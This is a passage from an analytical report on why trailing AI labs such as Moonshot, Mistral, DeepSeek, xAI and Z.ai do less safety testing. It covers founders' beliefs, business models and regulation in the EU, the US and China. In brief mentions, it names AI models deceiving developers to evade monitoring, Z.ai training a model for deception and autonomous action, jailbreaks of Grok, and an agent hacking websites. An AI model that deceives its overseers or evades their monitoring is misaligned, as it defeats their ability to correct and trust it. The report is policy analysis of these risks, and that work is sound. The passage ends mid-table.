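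Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the rise to two sources. One was security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between the main training run and post-training. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general programming tasks. Removing data suits open weights better than filters do, because its effect stays with the weights wherever they go.

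To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own tasks, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing while the software's usual defences are on. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts.

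| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model is still far better at exploiting known flaws than K3, which Moonshot had published three months earlier. General programming skill probably explains much of this, because a model that understands how a program works can often see how to break it. Keeping that skill was also commercially important. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, against 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

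Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier adds that the company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a relative standard, like the marginal-risk argument, so it loosens as the leading labs improve. Without the cuts to its hacking ability, K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, but with them it scored below.

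Moonshot designed the experiment and ran it on its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they can download only the version with the cuts. The experiment also allowed only three attempts per task. A determined attacker could make many more, and the difference between the two versions might then shrink. On the other hand, the hints and source code make the tasks easier than finding an unknown flaw in a program whose code is secret.

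The most important missing measurement is how quickly someone could restore what Moonshot removed. Anyone can collect public exploits and train K3.1 Pro on them, just as OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges. If a few days of training brought the score back to 90 per cent, the removal would stop only casual attackers. There is no such test in Maier's summary. The two labs' methods would work well together, since Moonshot's reduces a dangerous ability and OpenAI's measures how much of it an attacker can recover.

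Moonshot's motives are also uncertain. AsiaOne reports that, a week before the launch, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI that generates malware. Moonshot must have changed its training data before then, though it may have known about the proposal in advance. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had also reported that K3's safeguards were weak, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

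Moonshot published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro, but it did more safety work on K3.1 Pro than UK AISI and CAISI's findings suggest it had done on K3. Because its business model stayed the same, open weights can't explain why its safety work changed within about three months. They do help explain why Moonshot altered the training data instead of relying on filters that would not have survived the release.

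### Closed models with thin documents

Open weights do not appear to be the main cause of the safety gap, because a trailing lab that keeps its weights private did about as well as those that publish them. xAI offered Grok 4.1 through its own apps and API, so it could filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. xAI scored 0.65 on the Future of Life Institute's index, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish weights, averaged 0.64.

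The individual grades fit the explanation even less well. Open weights should matter most for safeguards and least for tests before launch. But xAI, the closed lab, did slightly better than the other four in risk assessment, with a D- against four Fs. In current harms, which depends more on how a model behaves in use, xAI received an F while Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, even though control over its own servers should have helped xAI most there. FAR.AI's jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 also show that hosting a model does not guarantee strong safeguards.

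One company is weak evidence for a general claim. Meta fits the explanation better, since it now keeps its best model closed and tests it thoroughly. Comparing companies also makes it hard to separate the effect of the business model from the effects of other differences, including their founders and finances.

Alibaba offers a cleaner comparison because it has switched between the two business models. Early in 2026 it made the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model available only through its API. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its top models, called Max. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely closed Qwen 3.6 for commercial reasons. Alibaba is a huge cloud provider, so it has the hardware to serve its own users, and customers who come for the model may buy other services. If he is right, Alibaba could have switched without changing its view of the risks. Its staff and government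 were the same for both releases.

If the business-model explanation is right, Alibaba should have described more safeguards, such as filters and monitoring on its own servers, for the closed Qwen 3.6 model than for the open Qwen 3.8. It should have done at least as many dangerous-capability evaluations for Qwen 3.8, since it cannot withdraw that model. Alibaba's documents for Qwen 3.5 Max, from the previous series, contained nothing on severe dangers. If the documents for the closed Qwen 3.6 model don't cover them either, Alibaba's habit of publishing weights can't be the reason for the omission.

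## What founders and leaders believe about risk

A lab's leader has to approve the cost of safety testing, and that person's view of the danger may decide the matter regardless of the lab's position, staff or business model. People who build AI disagree widely about the danger. Saillofest (2026) reports in *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* that in September 2026 one of Anthropic's leading engineers put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming years above 10 per cent. Seven months earlier, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had called such extreme risks science fiction.

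Scepticism like Mensch's could reduce a lab's safety work in three ways. A leader who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe will spend less on testing for one. People with such doubts are also more willing to start an AI company, so founders may be more sceptical than other experts. And a sceptical leader probably hires from circles where few people worry about catastrophe, which leaves few people in the lab to argue for the tests.

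### What testing is worth to a sceptic

Suppose a company is worth $20 billion and would lose all of it if its model caused a catastrophe. Testing costs $10 million a year and would prevent one such catastrophe in ten. A leader who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent should value the tests at $20 million a year, while one who puts it at 0.1 per cent should value them at $2 million, so only the first will pay for them. The second leader would skip the tests even with a two-year lead over every rival.

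Leaders who think the danger of an AI catastrophe is imaginary have no reason to set a level of ability that would change how their lab behaves, but leaders who only think their current model is too weak to cause one can still set that level. Disbelief in the danger therefore explains missing safety frameworks better than hurry or small budgets do.

However, disbelief in catastrophe should only affect work on preventing it. A sceptic who wants satisfied customers still has reason to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide or leaking private data.

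### Why doubters are more likely to start a lab

The link between doubt and founding a company is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it does more good than harm. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but it happens as soon as one person mistakenly judges it worthwhile. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the object's value.

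If N people each have a probability p of wrongly approving a step, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the true risk that a new AI lab will cause a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and people start a lab only if they think the risk is below 5 per cent. Ten possible founders make independent estimates, normally distributed around the true figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The cut-off is one standard deviation below the true risk, so each has about a 16 per cent chance of making an estimate below it. The chance that at least one of the ten starts a lab is therefore about 82 per cent.

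With three possible founders the chance would be 40 per cent, and with thirty it would be over 99 per cent. With ten, the lowest estimate would average between 2 and 3 per cent, so the most eager founder would think the risk was about a quarter of what it is.

Bostrom and colleagues emphasize that the problem arises even when, as in this example, everyone acts for the common good and errors in both directions are equally likely. Real founders also hope for money and fame, which would persuade some people with higher estimates to go ahead. But experts read the same papers and talk to one another, so their errors aren't independent. If shared errors accounted for half the variance in the estimates, the 82 per cent would fall to about 54 per cent.

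The same arithmetic applies to releasing the weights of a dangerous model, since only one lab has to judge the release safe and nobody can reverse it. Bostrom and colleagues advise people in this position to be more cautious as the number of others who could act increases. In one of their examples, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but if four people could act, each should require an estimate one standard deviation higher. They concede that history does not clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes that concession against them. The dispute is over whether acting alone usually does harm, and it doesn't affect the prediction that the people who act will be unusually optimistic.

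The curse cannot explain the safety gap by itself, because it predicts optimists at the head of every lab, including the leading ones. To explain why trailing labs do less safety work, doubters would also have to start later or progress more slowly, and there is some reason to think they start later. DeepMind began in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, when few investors took human-level AI seriously and their founders mostly had to believe in it themselves. Mensch started Mistral after ChatGPT showed him that there was a market, according to Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*. Expecting very powerful AI early on may have led some founders both to start sooner, which gave them a lead, and to worry more about it, which led them to do more safety work.

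### Mensch and Liang

In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence was "about creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. In February 2026 he dismissed the American chief executives' warnings as largely deliberate diversions. On 29 September, the day after OpenAI cancelled a model release on safety grounds, he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He had no plans to slow Mistral's own development.

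Mensch does acknowledge some dangers. He told CNBC that AI agents with many tools can behave unexpectedly and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its business customers with software for monitoring agents. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases* reports that he also told a French commission of inquiry that current models can orchestrate hacking attacks, and that Mistral's own models could find the vulnerabilities associated with Mythos. He had a commercial reason to say so, since he was arguing that the French army should not depend on Mythos. But if he was right, Mistral needed to test its models for hacking, whether or not AGI is a myth.

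Mensch's opinions explain only part of Mistral's record. A lab with his outlook would be expected to neglect remote dangers but work hard on present ones. The Future of Life Institute criticized Mistral's leaders for consistently playing down the dangers of frontier AI, and its reviewers gave the company an F for both existential safety and current harms.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, believes in AGI and has built the company around reaching it. The best source for his views is a transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, which leaked in July. The Chinese business site Huxiu published it but warned that speech-recognition software and AI had produced the text and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, cited verification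 by an institution involved in the investment.

Liang told the investors that he would publish the weights of even his strongest models because he saw no benefit in keeping them closed, according to iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the transcript. He expects AI to progress from today's agents to continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, and then to models that develop their own successors. He presented that last ability as a milestone, while the leading labs treat it as a danger and test for it.

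Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) summarizes Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors under five headings: the company's vision, the route to AGI, commercial strategy, competition and chips, and staff organisation. None of them is about safety. This suggests that safety was not a large part of what Liang wanted investors to know. It doesn't show that he thinks AI is safe, because the summary could have left out a passage on danger, and investors may not have asked about it.

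Liang's opinions probably count for more than most chief executives'. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in its first outside fundraising, and he put in 40 per cent of the money himself, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026). But he told investors that he works by consensus and that employees choose their own projects for about half their time, so a few researchers worried about biological weapons could presumably start testing for that risk without his instructions.

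The examples of Liang and Mensch show that a lab can do little safety work whether or not its leader expects AGI. It matters more whether the leader thinks very capable AI is dangerous, and whether he thinks preventing the danger is his company's job. Chinese companies may defer to the state on the second question.

### Zuckerberg, Z.ai and Moonshot

Mark Zuckerberg's public position on AI risk has changed. In a July 2017 Facebook live broadcast, he called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". In a July 2025 letter on what he called personal superintelligence, he acknowledged that such systems would raise new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta ran its full testing procedure on Muse Spark the following year.

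The order of events suggests that belief was not the whole cause. Meta promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write a safety framework, and it published its first one in February 2025, about five months before the letter. The letter came as Meta was preparing to keep its best models closed, and concern about safety is a convenient justification for that.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, made the same promise in Seoul but still has not published a framework. Labenz, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, treats the Chinese companies' unkept promises as a failure. Signing a commitment seems to be weak evidence of what a company's leaders prioritize.

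The evidence about Moonshot comes from its staff. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a journalist's visits to about ten Chinese AI and robotics companies with other foreign writers in spring 2026. Moonshot's technicians called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when they had so little computing power. One worried more about AI's effect on jobs than about extinction, and defined AGI as AI that could do his own job as well as he could.

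Researchers at several other labs also said they focused on the practical problems of current models. One developer's main difficulty was stopping an AI agent from hacking websites. The visitors met only a few people at each company, and their hosts wanted to make a good impression, so the sample is poor. But an employee trying to impress foreigners had little reason to call safety research overrated, so that remark is more credible than most.

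Moonshot's technicians gave a shortage of chips as their reason, so their remark could support the budget explanation as easily as the belief explanation. But Lingua Sinica found that labs with plenty of computing power also put problems off, which favours the belief explanation. The later decision to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro also fits the technicians' outlook, because hacking is a practical problem with current models that Moonshot could address without caring about superintelligence.

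### Musk

Elon Musk is the hardest case for the belief explanation. He called AI probably our biggest existential threat in 2014. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Hogg reports that in April 2024 Musk predicted AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025, and smarter than all of humanity within five years. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent.

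Fear of catastrophe is not enough to make a lab test its models. xAI failed the institute's index even though its founder fears catastrophe, and the report found no evidence of a meaningful safety team or of continuing work on existential safety.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues could reconcile Musk's words with his company's record. In that model, the more a team minds a rival's success, the less safety it chooses. When enmity, e, rises from 0.5 to 1, a team of capability 0.6 with two rivals of unknown capability cuts its safety level from 0.30 to 0.20. Someone terrified of what a rival would do with advanced AI has a high e and cuts more corners to prevent it. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, so he may well think the technology is more dangerous if OpenAI controls it than if he does.

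Musk may also believe in a different way to make AI safe. When he announced xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI designed to be as curious as possible would be safe because it would find humanity more interesting than a world without people. A founder who believes this has little reason to test whether a model can design a virus.

A leader's fear is therefore not enough to produce safety work, and Musk isn't the only example. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, signed the same 2023 letter and had discussed machines that surpass the human brain as early as 2015. He has called for as much investment in managing AI's risks as in developing it. Yet BAAI has not produced much safety research, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Zhou Bowen, who proposed the 45-degree line, leads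 another state-backed laboratory, which has one of China's largest groups of safety researchers.

### Where safety researchers come from

Staff who care about testing can push a lab towards it even if the chief executive is indifferent. In the United States and Britain, most such people come from a field that grew up outside companies and universities. Labenz describes how a few people with an unpopular idea could persuade one wealthy patron and work on it for a decade. METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and similar organisations came out of that field, and their staff share offices with visiting researchers in Berkeley and London. Nearby labs can recruit from these groups.

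China has no equivalent set of nonprofits. Its safety researchers mostly have ordinary academic careers at universities. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. The professor said they did not, and was curious whether Americans really did. The colleagues also did not read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario of how advanced AI might go wrong, which the professor considered too political.

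The computer scientist Michael I. Jordan makes a similar observation about California, as a criticism. In an interview with Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he said that young people at the leading companies live in a world where talk of catastrophe, which he considers science fiction, is common. If he is right about their social circle, that helps explain why some labs have many people who want to run dangerous-capability tests and others don't. A company in Hangzhou that hires good local engineers will end up with few such people even if its founder has no opinion about the risk.

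Mistral is a less clear example. Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris office before he co-founded the company, so he knew people who took AGI seriously, and he disagreed with them. His two co-founders came from Meta, where Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist, had long dismissed the fear that AI could cause human extinction.

If recruitment is the main cause, Chinese labs should begin to do more safety work as local researchers become available. Chinese researchers published a couple of papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's database, which Labenz cites. In July 2026 Tsinghua University in Beijing opened a safety hub modelled partly on the shared offices in Berkeley and London. The hub plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers. Graduates of such programmes will take a few years to reach the companies, and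 some companies may not want them. Chinese labs lack people whose careers depend on safety work, though they already read Western research on it. One researcher told the spring visitors that his team took some of its safety ideas from METR.

### Beliefs as excuses

Leaders may believe, or at least say, whatever suits their company. Hogg suggested in 2024 that Mensch's wish for light European regulation might explain why he dismissed the more alarming possibilities. Mensch also sells a European alternative to American models, so he gains when customers think his competitors are careless and their warnings are for show. Liang's view that closed models bring no benefit suits a company known for open ones.

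Leading labs have interests too, since a slowdown would suit companies already ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told tech companies in September to stop pretending their motives for slowing down were purely altruistic. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stop at the same time under terms outsiders can verify. The institute concluded from the behaviour of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that leaders' statements are an unreliable guide to what companies do.

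Not all scepticism comes from commercial interest. Jordan, who works at a French public research institute and has no stake in a trailing lab, has doubted the danger in print since 2019. Anthropic's founders took the danger seriously, and the company did a great deal of safety work even when its models were behind OpenAI's. Public statements in China need more careful reading, because prominent people there avoid contradicting the Communist Party. Logogram nevertheless argues that Chinese scientists' warnings are mostly sincere, or at least aimed at compatriots, since they are made in Chinese at domestic events and not promoted abroad.

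### Dating the belief

A belief about risk that leaders adopted only after their lab fell behind is probably an excuse for doing less safety work, while one they already held may be a cause. It is hard to tell which came first at Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, because they started in 2023 and were behind from the start. The closest substitute is what the founders believed before they started their companies. Musk began warning about AI nine years before xAI existed, so his beliefs clearly came first, but they would lead us to expect more safety work than the lab has done.

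Zuckerberg's scepticism about AI risk is the clearest case of a belief that came before a lab fell behind. He was sceptical in 2017, when Facebook had one of the strongest AI research groups in the world, so he wasn't making excuses for a trailing lab. By 2025 Meta was behind, yet he sounded less sceptical, the opposite of what we would expect if falling behind made leaders sceptical. This makes it harder to argue that a lab's position alone determines what its leaders say about risk, although his commercial reasons for closing Meta's models may have influenced his change in tone.

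The other half of the check is whether leaders keep the belief after their lab catches up. Mensch may soon be a test case. On 8 October 2026, two days after launching Mistral Large 4, he told a French radio station that the company was only a few months from catching the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He was still playing down apocalyptic risks. If Mistral catches up and he keeps doing so while the company publishes no tests for severe dangers, his scepticism probably wasn't a result of trailing.

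If a leader who was sceptical about AI risk became worried as their lab caught up, the reason would be hard to identify. Catching up gives a lab a more dangerous model as well as a better rank, so an honest sceptic could change their mind because of what the model did. Timing would help to distinguish the two explanations. A leader who responds to evidence should become worried soon after an alarming test result or incident, wherever the lab ranks, while one who responds to rank should become worried once the lab has a lead to protect.

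## Home-country rules and expectations

A government can make a lab run safety tests even if the lab's leaders think the tests are pointless. If some countries have laxer rules than others, we would expect their labs to do less safety work, whatever their position in the race. Custom may matter too. Some companies expect to write and publish their own safety rules, while others expect the state to write the rules and check compliance in private. A lab that leaves standards to the state might test its models but publish nothing.

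### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding rules on severe risks. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document it and respect copyright. The Act puts the most capable models, which could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society, in a category called "systemic risk". Their makers must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

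A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Those that sign agree to write a safety framework with measurable thresholds, use it when deciding whether to release a model, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. Signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

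The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. The Next Web reports a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*.

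### American states and the White House

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Future of Life Institute compared their main clauses for its reviewers. All three laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, and the review before the company releases the model or uses it widely in-house. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

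Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These are a breach of the model's weights that causes injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, other than in a test. A lab whose own tests showed that a model could help design a virus would have no incident to report. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

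New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's framework requirement has the same threshold, although smaller frontier developers there still have to report incidents. Exempting small companies makes sense if testing has high fixed costs, but it leaves out the labs likely to do the least safety work if the staffing explanation is right. The threshold can't explain differences among the American labs in the institute's index, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million, and California counts affiliates' revenue, which brings in xAI through its owner, SpaceX.

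The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord therefore covers two trailing labs, Meta and, through SpaceX, xAI. It is too recent to have influenced any of the safety documents discussed so far.

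### China

China regulates AI services but mostly does not regulate the underlying models. To offer a chatbot to the public, a company must pass a provincial review and then a national one by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which keeps a registry of approved services, according to Cognitive Revolution. Companies deal with the agency weekly and sometimes daily. In 2023 the government held back launches for about six months while officials wrote standards, so Chinese regulators can slow their own industry.

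The reviews concentrate on content. Rules from 2023 require a company to remove unlawful output, correct the model where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. Graylin and colleagues report that people close to the regulators define safety as security and control of information, and pay little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. Shanghai and Shenzhen have stricter rules for high-risk AI, but the Future of Life Institute notes that these don't apply to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. A national policy document recommends tight control of models to prevent their use in developing weapons of mass destruction, but it is only guidance.

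Rules that cover only services also leave a gap for open-weight models. Labenz found that Chinese officials and researchers were comfortable with open release partly because they believe the state can undo it at home. The state can press cloud companies to drop a model and can probably find unregistered operators by their electricity use. No other government can do this, so a release that China could reverse at home is permanent everywhere else. The gap widens as Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, a trend Graylin observed in July.

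### Three failing labs under three legal systems

Labs in countries with stricter rules do not consistently score higher in the index, and the three failing labs are American, Chinese and French. The five American-owned labs average 1.78, the three Chinese labs average 0.74, and Mistral, whose home has the strictest law on severe risks, scored 0.33. The American labs range from 0.65 to 2.66, a wider gap than between any two of these regional results. Mistral is the only European company in the index, so its score may have more to do with the company than with Europe.

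The timing also weakens the comparison, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the EU's law. The institute's next edition will be a fairer test of that law.

### What EU law requires of Mistral

The simple claim could also hold if the EU's severe-risk duties don't cover Mistral. Its models are general-purpose, so the documentation and copyright rules are relevant. But ActuIA notes that open models are exempt from the documentation duties if they meet certain conditions, such as making no money and collecting no personal data. Models with systemic risk lose that exemption, and the duties to test for severe harm apply only to them.

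Mistral has signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing doesn't mean that the severe-risk duties apply to a company, because a company with no systemic-risk model may still sign the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Mistral's newest model, Large 4, is probably close to the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations and could be on either side of it. Mistral says in its launch announcement that the model has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and that it was trained on 3,800 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so Large 4 would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, which suggests that Large 4 may be below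 the threshold. But each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common training precision, and if the cluster managed a third of that speed, it would pass 10²⁵ operations in about five weeks.

Regulators rely heavily on the companies for such figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several organisations told EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

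A trailing lab may have another way to avoid some of the Act's requirements. The Act's definition rests mainly on whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only five to fifteen companies would qualify, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A company above the computing threshold can try to show that its model doesn't meet this definition. Being months behind the leaders, which some labs use as a practical argument for doing less testing, can therefore be a legal argument too.

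Mistral would find that argument awkward to make about Large 4, because it advertises the model as one of the world's five best on Artificial Analysis's index of hacking and defence skills, and as better than leading closed models at one visual task. It also reports that Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and patching real software flaws. Part of that lead is due to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra declining the task, which leaves them with scores near zero.

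Mistral released Large 4 more carefully than its last place in the index would suggest. It opened a preview on its own servers on 6 October and published the weights just over three weeks later, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (29 October 2026). In between, it planned to have security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with looser restrictions. EU guidance on systemic risk suggests measures such as staged access and vetted users, according to Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU*. The guidance also suggests limiting the release of weights, which gives an open-weight company a commercial reason to stay out of the systemic-risk category.

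Because this came two months after the Commission gained its powers, the law may have influenced Mistral. But Z.ai, which has taken no public position on the code, also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August. Concern about a model's hacking ability may be enough to cause a short delay without legal pressure.

The Commission has so far directed its questions at the leading labs. Uuk reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations of both could open this month. If trailing labs conclude that the Commission scrutinizes only the leaders, the law will do less to close the safety gap.

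### Who writes the standards

Seven of the nine companies in the index signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. The five American-owned signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, London-based Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have all published one, while the other two, Z.ai and Mistral, have not. Scores don't split by home country in the same way, since xAI has a framework and a failing grade.

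Labenz's best guess is that the Chinese signatories and their government have settled on a division of labour in which the state sets standards and a company that published its own would be overstepping. This would fit Graylin's observation that Chinese labs treat safety as compliance. If Labenz is right, outsiders can infer less from an empty public record at a Chinese lab than at an American one.

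However, the three Chinese labs in the index have also signed a set of domestic pledges, last updated in July 2025, under which each company should "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". This is close to what the Seoul commitments call for. Since the domestic pledges already encourage companies to set baselines, publishing some would be unlikely to offend the Chinese government. The labs have not published any, and one of the institute's reviewers dismissed the pledges as generic.

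Custom explains Mistral's case less well, although European practice may have something in common with China's. A company that follows the EU code has to show its safety framework to the Commission's AI Office but generally doesn't have to publish the full text, whereas California's law requires publication on the company's website. Mistral could in principle have a framework that only regulators have seen, but it would still have broken its promise in Seoul to publish one.

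### Z.ai's answers

According to its answers to the institute's survey, Z.ai reports more to the government than to the public. Z.ai said its written policy requires it to notify the responsible regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, even if the model will never be released. OpenAI said it has no written requirement to notify anyone in that situation. Z.ai also has contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour procedure for reaching them about particular dangers.

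Z.ai also reported that before releasing its flagship model, it trained the model to excel at dangerous tasks in one area, deception and autonomous action, to see how capable it could become. OpenAI reported no such training for GPT-5.5. The institute still gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment because it had published almost no results for the reviewers to grade.

Disbelief in the danger does not explain this silence well. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. No other company in the index had a leader who signed. His support for a government ban is consistent with Z.ai leaving its safety standards to the government.

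Outsiders can't check the answers, and a company answering a safety survey has reason to make its procedures sound thorough. The companies also answered after the institute told them it would publish the responses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that disclosure would be overstepping. The institute's reviewers criticized deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" in planning for highly advanced AI.

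A stronger objection is that five of ten major Chinese companies had published safety evaluations in Concordia AI's 2026 count, although all ten work under the same regulator and customs. Those customs evidently allow companies to publish, and the fact that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment in November also suggests this. Chinese expectations seem to allow companies not to publish without requiring them to stay silent, so something else must determine which ones do. Labenz suggests that the established companies have more to lose than the startups.

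If Chinese labs do follow the state's priorities, they should do more about severe risks when the state asks them to, and there are signs that it may. In his speech at the Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping called for faster progress on safeguards against loss of control, and for monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI under human control. A draft cybercrime law would require companies to monitor for the mass production of malicious code. But Graylin found that regulators at the Shanghai conference were still focused on information, so the speech has yet to change companies' weekly dealings with the agency.

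### Labs that help to write the rules

Labs that leave standards to their home state can still influence them, because some sit on the committees that write them. DeepSeek helped draft China's national standard on basic security for generative AI services, which covers training data, models and safety assessments but not frontier risks. Alibaba helped write the binding standard on labelling AI-generated content.

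American companies influence the rules they face by lobbying. In 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that was earlier and tougher than SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the Illinois law, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. In Europe, OpenAI and Meta lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models while the AI Act was still a draft. Musk supported SB 1047, but xAI has taken no position on SB 53.

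It is risky to treat a law as an outside force acting on a lab. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, were already doing much of what the Illinois law requires when they endorsed it. Companies that already do the work can more easily support a requirement to do it, and they gain if it then binds their rivals.

### Frameworks and legal deadlines

The best evidence that law changes behaviour comes from the labs' own frameworks. The institute found that all five American-owned companies had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In their frameworks, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI define severe harm in figures that can be compared with those in the state laws. Google DeepMind refers to severe harm without defining it, and Meta lists specific outcomes instead.

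| Source | Last updated | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
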